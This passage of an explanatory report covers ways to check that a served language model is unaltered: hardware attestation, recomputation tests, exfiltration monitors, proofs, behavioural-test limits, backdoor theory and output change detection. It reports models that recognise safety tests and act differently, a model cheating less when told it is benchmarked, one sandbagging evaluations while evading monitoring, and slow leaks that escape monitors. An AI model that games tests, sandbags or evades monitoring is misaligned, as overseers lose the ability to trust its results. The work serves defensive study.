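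This arrangement moves trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues note. The verifier relies on the manufacturer to protect its master keys, write sound firmware and build chips that do not leak secrets. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the method ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

The verifier also needs an approved value to compare the measurement with. If the serving software is open source and the developer publishes a hash of the weights, outsiders can compute that value themselves. With a closed model, a customer could confirm that this week's measurement matches last week's, but would have to trust the provider about which model it represents.

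A measurement covers only what someone chose to measure, as it was at that moment. It may leave out the system prompt, retrieved documents and stored memory. It also leaves out software in front of the server, so it would not have exposed Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. Attestation, like a signature check, cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when they were approved.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected mode slows a model by running Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without that mode.

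| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% fewer |

Commercial providers serve many users at once and charge by the token, so the 2.88% loss probably matters most to them. The test used one GPU, but large models run across many, and protecting the traffic between them may increase the loss.

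### Why honest reruns differ

Recomputation needs no special chip. The operator logs requests and answers, reruns a random sample of the requests on a trusted copy, and compares the results. If the same request always produced exactly the same answer, a single different word would reveal a problem.

Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two open models, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. None of the answers exactly matched those from local copies of the models.

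The same model can answer the same question differently, mainly because of rounding, which also makes training runs hard to repeat. Rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and serving software constantly changes that order. It groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits up its sums, so an answer can change when the server is busier. Another type of GPU or version of the software may also split the sums differently. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, can vary further because other requests in the batch can affect which subnetworks a token uses.

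*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a similar effect on servers that save time by having the model check several drafted tokens in one pass instead of producing them one by one. Checking four at a time changed the output within 128 tokens on 90 of 150 prompts.

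Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that much of this variation can be removed. Its replacement GPU routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so a rerun on the same hardware and software gives an identical result. An operator could then test for an exact match. The routines are somewhat slower because they cannot switch to the fastest arrangement for each load. The operator's servers and trusted copy must also use the same type of chip and the same software. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that many real services can do this, since such services often mix several types of GPU, so they designed a test that tolerates small differences.

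### Token-DiFR

Comparing whole answers exaggerates small differences, because once one token changes, the rest of the text may change too. If each token has a 0.5% chance of differing, the chance that all 128 tokens of an answer match is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. Nearly half of the answers from the approved system would therefore fail the comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by running the trusted copy on the served answer and checking, at each position, which token it would have generated after the same preceding text. The copy can process the whole answer in one pass, which is more efficient than generating it from scratch.

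Most services add randomness to the choice. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise and picks the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. Here is an invented example for a sentence about the sky:

| Token | Score on trusted copy | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
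| grey | 1.80 | 0.49 | 2.29 |
| clear | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.70 |

The trusted copy picks "blue". If the server returned "grey", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "clear", the gap is 0.60, which rounding is much less likely to explain. Token-DiFR caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the averages from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. They scored it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), counting only thresholds that raised false alarms on at most 1% of batches from unaltered systems. With 300 tokens of output, it scored above 0.999 at detecting weights compressed to four bits. Compression of the model's short-term working data to eight bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens,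 because slightly altered systems still produce the same token more than 95% of the time and matches give no evidence of a change.

The method missed some changes when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a simulated bug that chose between the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. It detected both when the verifier's hardware and software matched the server's. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also improved detection.

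The verifier needs the weights and the seed, so this method is mainly useful to developers and to organisations that run their own copy of the model. Customers of a service that hosts an open model can use it today by requesting greedy answers, which need no seed. That would expose an unintentional error, but a dishonest provider could treat such requests differently from ordinary traffic.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It detected four-bit compression of the model from two tokens, but the server has to save the records as it runs. The method also cannot check how the server selected tokens, since a provider could compute valid records for text it generated another way.

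### Checking every answer without constant alarms

Token-DiFR tests one batch at a time, so false alarms accumulate when an operator runs it all day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) builds on Token-DiFR to address this problem. It considers a compromised server that leaks secrets by altering its choice of words. In this attack, the code that picks tokens has been changed, but the weights may be intact.

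Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspiciously large mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is the highest plausible rate of such answers on an honest server, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Take q = 0.05 and λ = 10, the largest value the method would then allow. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5, and any other answer halves it. On an honest server the average multiplier is at most 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem then limits the chance that it will ever reach 200 to one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Three suspicious answers in a row would take it from 1 to about 1,158. The real monitor adjusts λ as it goes and averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "large".

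Half of the method's overall false-alarm limit of 1% comes from the alarm threshold of 200. The other half allows for the chance that the operator underestimated q. The limit holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to estimate q, so the operator may have to estimate q again after a routine software update.

The experiments replayed 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each of four models. The new monitor raised no alarms on honest streams. An earlier rule, which raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, raised false alarms on more than 98% of them. The new monitor caught every stream from an attacker without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker with the seed was harder to catch, and the results depended heavily on how noisy the honest model was.

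| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Streams caught, attacker with seed, highest leak rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 1.7% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest mismatches were more frequent and more often large, which made it hard for the monitor to recognise deliberate ones. On all four models, the monitor missed nearly all attacks at the lowest leak rate when the attacker had the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that leaks this slow might still carry small secrets, even if too slow to copy a whole model. Reducing honest variation is therefore a security measure for operators as well as a convenience.

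### Proofs for customers without the weights

Customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, so they cannot rerun the computation to check it. Cryptographers are trying to find ways for the provider to prove that it did the computation correctly without revealing the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider publishes a hash of its model in advance, and an auditor poses as an ordinary user and then demands proofs for randomly chosen requests.

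According to *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), full proofs for large models take orders of magnitude more computation and memory than ordinary use. Song reports that the most efficient system he knows of takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes to read the prompt. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) claims that its method adds only 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% for the customer, on the open model LLaMA2. An improvement this large would need independent testing before anyone relied on it.

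Song's own system, which the independent researcher describes in a preprint, reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights still took 450 seconds on a GPU, though checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computing work is wrong. That may be enough for a customer who suspects a provider of using a cheaper model, but altering a few weights could affect too little of the computation to guarantee detection.

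### Which checks would notice the Eclypsium change

| Check | Would it notice weights altered in memory? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the stored file | No, because the file is unchanged |
| Attestation at start-up | No, if the change came after the measurement |
| New hash of the weights in memory | Yes, if the change is still there and the program doing the hashing is sound |
| Rerunning answers on a separate machine | Yes, if the sample includes enough affected answers |
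| Monitoring of memory access | Possibly, if the intruder does not control the monitor |

The hardware that supports attestation might prevent the change even where the measurement would not reveal it. Corvex says its system keeps readable weights only in protected GPU memory, out of the host machine's reach. If that is true, an intruder who can write to the server's ordinary memory would find no weights there to edit.

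Hashing the weights in memory is the most direct check. The operator has to compute the reference value from the weights as loaded, not from the stored file. An hourly check would miss a change that someone made and reversed between two checks.

NVIDIA recommends running security software on a separate processor, so that an intruder who takes over the main machine cannot switch the software off. *vera bluefield 4 stx*, a web page on one of the company's 2026 products, lists a feature that inspects the main machine's memory from such a processor. Its stated purpose is to catch misbehaving AI agents, not to compare billions of weights with a reference. The processor is a data processing unit, the type of component from which Eclypsium's attack can start, so the operator has to secure it as carefully as the main machine.

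Recomputation can detect an altered model even if the operator doesn't know what to look for, because the trusted copy lacks the alteration. In the chest-pain example, the approved model would presumably have given the advice to stay at home a low score, producing a large gap. But the operator has to rerun an affected answer to see this. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, the operator reruns a random 1% of them, and the change affects ten. The chance of rerunning at least one affected answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, each day, and about 95% over 30 days. The operator would also need to score each answer separately, since averaging over a large batch could hide one bad answer.

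Running the trusted copy on different hardware makes its answers vary more from the running system's even when neither has been altered, but it guards against a fault in the chips themselves. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes a laboratory attack on image models in which the model passes its checks and the chip supplies the harmful part. The trusted copy should also be on a separate management network. Otherwise, an intruder who reached both machines could make the same change to each, so their answers would still match.

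## What passing a behavioural test can prove

Even without a trusted copy to rerun answers on, an operator can send the system test prompts and look for bad answers. If it finds none, that is some evidence that bad answers are rare, though usually weaker evidence than a long list of passes suggests.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a system misbehaves on a share p of requests, and an operator draws N test requests independently from the same mix that users send. Each test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is

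(1 − p)ᴺ

To find the highest rate p that could plausibly produce a clean result, the operator sets the probability of that result, (1 − p)^N, to 5% and solves for p. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/N.

After 10,000 tests with no bad answers, the rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.03%. In a service that answers 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 bad answers a day.

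| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the rate | Possible events a day in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a result this clean would occur less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. An operator who screens many versions this way may eventually pass a bad one.

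Raising the confidence level adds relatively few tests compared with looking for rarer behaviour. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, Srivastava (2026) calculates that finding a behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,996 tests for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. A rate ten times lower needs ten times as many tests.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader recognises every bad answer. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit near 3%. If the 10,000 tests are independent but the grader recognises only half the bad answers, the limit doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. The limit also applies only to behaviour that the grader checks for. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure flattery, so running more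 of them would not have detected it.

### When tests differ from use

The assumption that test conditions resemble actual use is the hardest to satisfy. Srivastava describes a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. The car may pass, but an owner in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day and fails on a type of request that makes up 1% of them but only one in a million test prompts. A run of 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of containing no such request. The operator would then calculate an upper limit of 3,000 bad answers a day, when the true number is 100,000.

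Better analysis of the same results can't fix this. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that misbehaves only on certain inputs, where those inputs make up a share ε of the tests and a share δ of real use. However an evaluator estimates the failure rate in use from m random tests, the average error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where L, between 0 and 1, is how much worse the unsafe model behaves on those inputs. With the numbers above and L = 1, the error is at least about 0.25 percentage points, or 25,000 requests a day. The two models usually give identical test results, so no formula can tell them apart.

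Srivastava also considers testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. In the worst case, where every possible question has the same small chance of hitting the bad inputs, adapting gives them no advantage. Real faults tend to be less scattered, so a tester who follows up odd answers would probably do better than the theorem implies.

An attacker who plants a backdoor decides how much tests differ from real use. If the trigger is eight lowercase letters and the tester knows only that, there are about 209 billion possible strings. Ten million tests, each with a different string, would have about one chance in 21,000 of including the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger's form may never include it, however large the test set, because further prompts from the same source will resemble the earlier ones. The attacker, however, can send the trigger whenever it is useful.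 Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, and ordinary tests might well contain one without the other.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can correctly measure the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications without learning that the company can get any customer's loan approved by making a tiny change to the application.

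### Catching the trigger in use

A defender may have better odds with an easier question. Rather than asking whether a model contains a backdoor, the defender can wait for an input to arrive and ask whether that input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no to each input.
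2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which pair it is.

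A defender who guesses whether a function is the original or the altered one is right half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a type of function defendable if some strategy is right with high enough probability against every attacker. The trigger must be drawn at random, because if attackers could choose it, they could make the two functions mirror images of each other, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one the original.

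A defender with unlimited computing power can detect a changed answer if such changes are rare enough. The defender trains new functions on random samples of the suspect function's answers. If the samples are small enough, most contain no changed answers, so most of the new functions learn the original behaviour. The defender then runs them on the suspicious input and rejects it if most of their answers differ from the suspect function's.

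The more flexible that type of function is, the rarer the changes must be. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which such functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, the fraction of inputs on which the altered function differs. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the altered function differs on one input in a million, the defender would train each new function on about 200,000 answers and, by the constants in the proof, win at least about 98.5% of the time. If the altered function differed on one input in 1,000, the proof would not guarantee that the defender does better than guessing.

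This strategy takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large problem. If a fast algorithm can learn the type of function being defended, a fast defence exists too. But Christiano and colleagues show, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can scramble the code of general programs of moderate size so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing.

Some defences don't use learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, and a rare exception has to be at the end of a long path. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million will follow a given path of 20 questions. So the defender can count the questions that a suspicious input went through and reject it if there were too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines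 how the function arrived at its answer. They hope that others will find similar defences for more complicated models.

### What the theorems mean for language models

The impossibility result covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when testers see only outputs. For testers who can also read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for particular simple training methods, which are very different from those used for language models. The result does not show that anyone has put an undetectable backdoor in a commercial language model.

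The theorem also concerns a buyer who has no trusted record of the model. Even a tester who could query the clean original beside the altered version would not find an input on which they differ, but comparing the two models' hashes would reveal the difference immediately. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detecting later tampering, and it gives operators a strong reason to record a model before anyone can tamper with it.

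Christiano and colleagues' positive result is hard to apply to language models. If a model with 70 billion weights had a VC dimension of 70 billion, the proof would guarantee a 95% chance of winning only if the altered behaviour affected fewer than about one input in 20 trillion. Nobody could train as many replacement models as the proof requires. Their negative result is also somewhat removed from practice, since they think their scrambled construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They add that a trained network may still be hard to interpret, but that access to its training process might give a defender enough information to find the trigger.

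Defenders are better placed against a backdoor that an attacker installs only by attaching chosen answers to training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if training on those examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

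Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's model applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

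But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an operator who has them already knows something is wrong. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing tool that searches the model for likely triggers. This worked well for triggers made of a few strings. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as an intruder might.

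Researchers are also trying the runtime approach on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) evaluates detectors on planted backdoors, including one designed to evade detectors that read a model's internal activity.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles a model with a backdoor. Its trigger is the absence of signs of a test, which is normal in everyday use. Christiano and colleagues say they studied backdoors because of this possibility.

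Models now often recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI relied on, published in November by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They ran six models on a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

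Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their performance seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

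Anthropic measures awareness from inside the model. A judge model scores transcripts of automated audits from 1 to 10, based on readouts of the audited model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes these figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model:

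| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which count written mentions of testing in models' reasoning. Such mentions probably understate how often models recognise a test, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

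cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, an operator can't correct the test results. For an earlier model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic said in May that the effects appeared modest. A small outside experiment suggests that this may no longer be true of its newest models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line took the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

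Awareness of a test made the OpenAI models look worse and Fable 5.2 look better, so operators can't assume that test results are always biased in the same direction. Test awareness also complicates the search for changes, because a new version that recognises more tests than the old one may score differently even though it treats users exactly as before.

If a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, the tests it recognises cannot count towards N in the 3/N limit. Suppose it recognises 83.7% of tests, the highest rate that Hsu and Arnesen found. Only 1,630 of 10,000 clean tests would then count, and the upper limit would rise from 0.03% to about 0.18%. That is about 18,000 events a day if the model never suspects a test in real use. If it recognised every test, a clean result would set no limit.

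Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The card also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. That experiment shows what the model can do under instruction, and OpenAI otherwise found it better aligned than its predecessor.

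Making tests more realistic helps for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even when a simulation is based on real conversations, a model can recognise it as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Grading a random sample of live answers avoids this problem because the requests are real. The 3/N limit then applies to the period sampled, but it doesn't cover a trigger that the attacker has not yet sent.

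### Ordinary faults

Most changes to AI systems involve no attacker, so worst-case theorems arguably have little bearing on them. A server with the wrong settings makes the same kinds of errors in tests as in normal use. If a fault spoils 1% of answers, 300 random tests, which any operator can run, have a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer.

Behavioural tests can catch faults that are both frequent and visible. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault was frequent but often hard to see. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and reached 16% in the worst hour. If every misrouted request had produced an obviously bad answer, about 370 tests sent through the same servers would probably have caught the fault at the start, and 18 would have been enough at the peak. But the model often recovered from its mistakes, and the company's evaluations missed the problem for weeks. If only one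 in 20 affected answers had been visibly wrong, about 7,500 tests would have been needed for the same chance of catching the fault at the start.

A bad answer is evidence of a fault only if the healthy system would not have produced it. Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply meet that standard. A coding mistake usually doesn't, because approved models make such mistakes too, so the operator has to show that they have become more common.

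## Comparing outputs over time to detect a change

A customer who cannot see a model's weights can still save some of its answers on the day of approval, ask the same questions later and compare the two sets. Unlike an ordinary behavioural test, this doesn't require anyone to know what a bad answer looks like. But a model's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model, so the customer has to judge whether the two sets differ by more than this ordinary variation.

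### Two samples of output

A model's answers to a given prompt follow some distribution P on the first date and Q on the second. The null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, which means that P = Q for every prompt. The customer sees only a sample from each distribution. A test measures how much the two samples differ with a single number, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number is larger than chance would usually produce.

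Most of the ordinary variation is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which the customer can often set. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and at 0.1 the second token appears about once in 22,000 tries. Rounding adds some variation between runs, even at a temperature of zero.

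### Counting words

Simple text features are enough to tell many models apart. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They recorded features of each text, such as its word count, its emotional tone and how predictable it was to GPT-2, an early language model. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the samples. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For instance, if 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points.

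Two of the models were text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The largest gap in predictability between them was 36.5 points, based on 22,000 texts from each. In samples of that size, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.3 points only 5% of the time, so a complete replacement would be easy to detect.

A partial replacement is harder to detect because the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of texts the new model writes. If that share is 4%, the expected gap is 4% of 36.5, or about 1.5 points, which is just large enough to detect. At 1%, the gap is under 0.4 points, and detecting it would take roughly 280,000 texts in each sample. Dima and colleagues studied such mixtures because a provider might switch models while the customer is still collecting a sample. Word count was their most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it distinguished 97% of pairs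 whose mixtures differed by three percentage points, but none that differed by two.

The test can also detect an altered system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal prompt, then 3,000 more after adding a line that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and told it to ignore that description. Individual reviews looked normal, but the average tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420, far too large a drop to be due to chance. A line about being the brightest and happiest model also lowered the average, to 0.480, so someone who saw only the shift in tone would have guessed wrong about what that line said.

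These samples are expensive. The 22,000 texts from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came to about 6.2 million tokens, which would cost roughly $75 at the $12 per million that later researchers assumed for GPT-4.1. Running benchmarks repeatedly is expensive too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day for $5 a day and closed after 40 days.

### Comparing whole answers

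*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, needs far fewer answers because it compares their wording directly. The method, known as MET, lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages:

D = (matches within the old sample) + (matches within the new sample) − 2 × (matches between the samples)

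Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, an old and a new answer would match about as often as two answers from the same sample, and D would be close to zero. Statisticians call this kind of measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

A typical MET check uses 25 prompts and collects ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. The customer can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones or, for an open-weight model, with those of a trusted copy. The researchers released a million answers from five models so that others could test such methods. The set includes answers from compressed models, models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) and commercial services.

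### Log probabilities

A sampled token shows which token the software picked but not how close the others came. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave its top few tokens. This is grey-box access. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these numbers as follows:

1. The tester sends the prompt "x" repeatedly and requests one token of output each time, with its log probabilities.
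2. For each token that appears in the lists, the tester averages its log probability on each date.
3. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. A program pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S, many times over. The share of random splits that give at least the observed S is the p-value.

For example, one token's average might go from −0.50 to −0.58 and another's from −1.20 to −1.06. The absolute differences are 0.08 and 0.14, and their mean, S, is 0.11. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a value that large, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester would normally conclude that something changed.

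The random splits account for run-to-run variation. GPT-4.1's log probabilities for "x" varied over two weeks, but they stayed around a steady average, and the method tests only whether the average has changed. The choice of prompt hardly matters, since a 33-token prompt did only about one percentage point better than a single letter.

The main limitation is that many services do not return log probabilities. The researchers requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter.

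### Inputs on which two tokens tie

The same four researchers, with two new colleagues, then looked for a method that would be nearly as sensitive using text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, the model picks among the tied tokens at random. Even a slight change to the weights usually leaves one token with the highest score, and the model then outputs that token every time.

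The researchers measure how visible a small change is by a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) · hᵀ J<sub>z</sub>ᵀ Σ(p) J<sub>z</sub> h

Here h is the direction in which the weights move, J<sub>z</sub> records how much each token's score responds to each weight, and Σ(p) describes the randomness in the choice of token. The raised ᵀ only marks a matrix turned on its side. With two tokens the formula becomes much simpler:

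SNR² = p(1 − p) · d²/τ²

where p is the probability of the first token and d is how far a unit of change moves the gap between the two scores.

Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. It increases 1/τ², so a given difference in scores has more influence on the choice. If one token is ahead, it also pushes p towards 1, which shrinks p(1 − p) towards zero. This shrinking is exponential, so it eventually outweighs the increase in 1/τ². When the tokens tie, p stays at one half at every temperature, and only the increase in 1/τ² remains. The table shows the result for d = 1.

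| Temperature | SNR², tokens tied | SNR², first token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if there is a tie and falls to zero otherwise. The exception is a change that moves the tied scores by exactly the same amount and so preserves the tie, but almost no direction of change does this.

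The ratio also determines how often the best possible test will miss a change. For example, a test might use 100 samples and a 5% false-alarm rate to look for a change that moves the gap by 0.1. If the tokens start out tied, the researchers' large-sample formula gives a miss rate of about 87% at a temperature of 1 and 0.04% at a temperature of 0.1. If one token starts ahead by 1, the miss rate at a temperature of 0.1 is 94%, barely better than the 95% from raising alarms at random.

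Exact ties are common in practice, even though they should be extremely rare because scores can take any value. The researchers attribute this to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to run-to-run variation. To find border inputs, where these ties occur, a tester sends many one-token prompts, three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps any that produce more than one answer. This kind of search found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints.

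The method's success depends on the service as well as the model. In an earlier search, the researchers found about 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service and none on Amazon's, after nearly 15,000 requests. The method also fails where a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the model's first token.

### Three draws, ten draws and five inputs

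In its simplest form, B3IT compares the set of tokens seen on the first date with the set seen later, and raises an alarm if either contains a token that the other lacks. The tester can take many reference samples because they are needed only once. The experiments used 50, which is enough to make it almost certain that both tied tokens appear.

The later checks have to be small, and small samples cause false alarms. If the model has not changed, each new answer is equally likely to be either token, so the chance that three answers are all the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The test then reports a change that did not happen, because one of the two tokens is missing. With ten answers, the chance of this false alarm is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

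Ten answers to one prompt would therefore control false alarms, but they could miss a change that barely affects that prompt's tie, or one that changes only how often each of the two tokens appears. Using several prompts gives the tester more chances to notice a change. The researchers found that ten answers to each of five prompts worked better than 50 answers to one, and settled on five prompts with three answers each.

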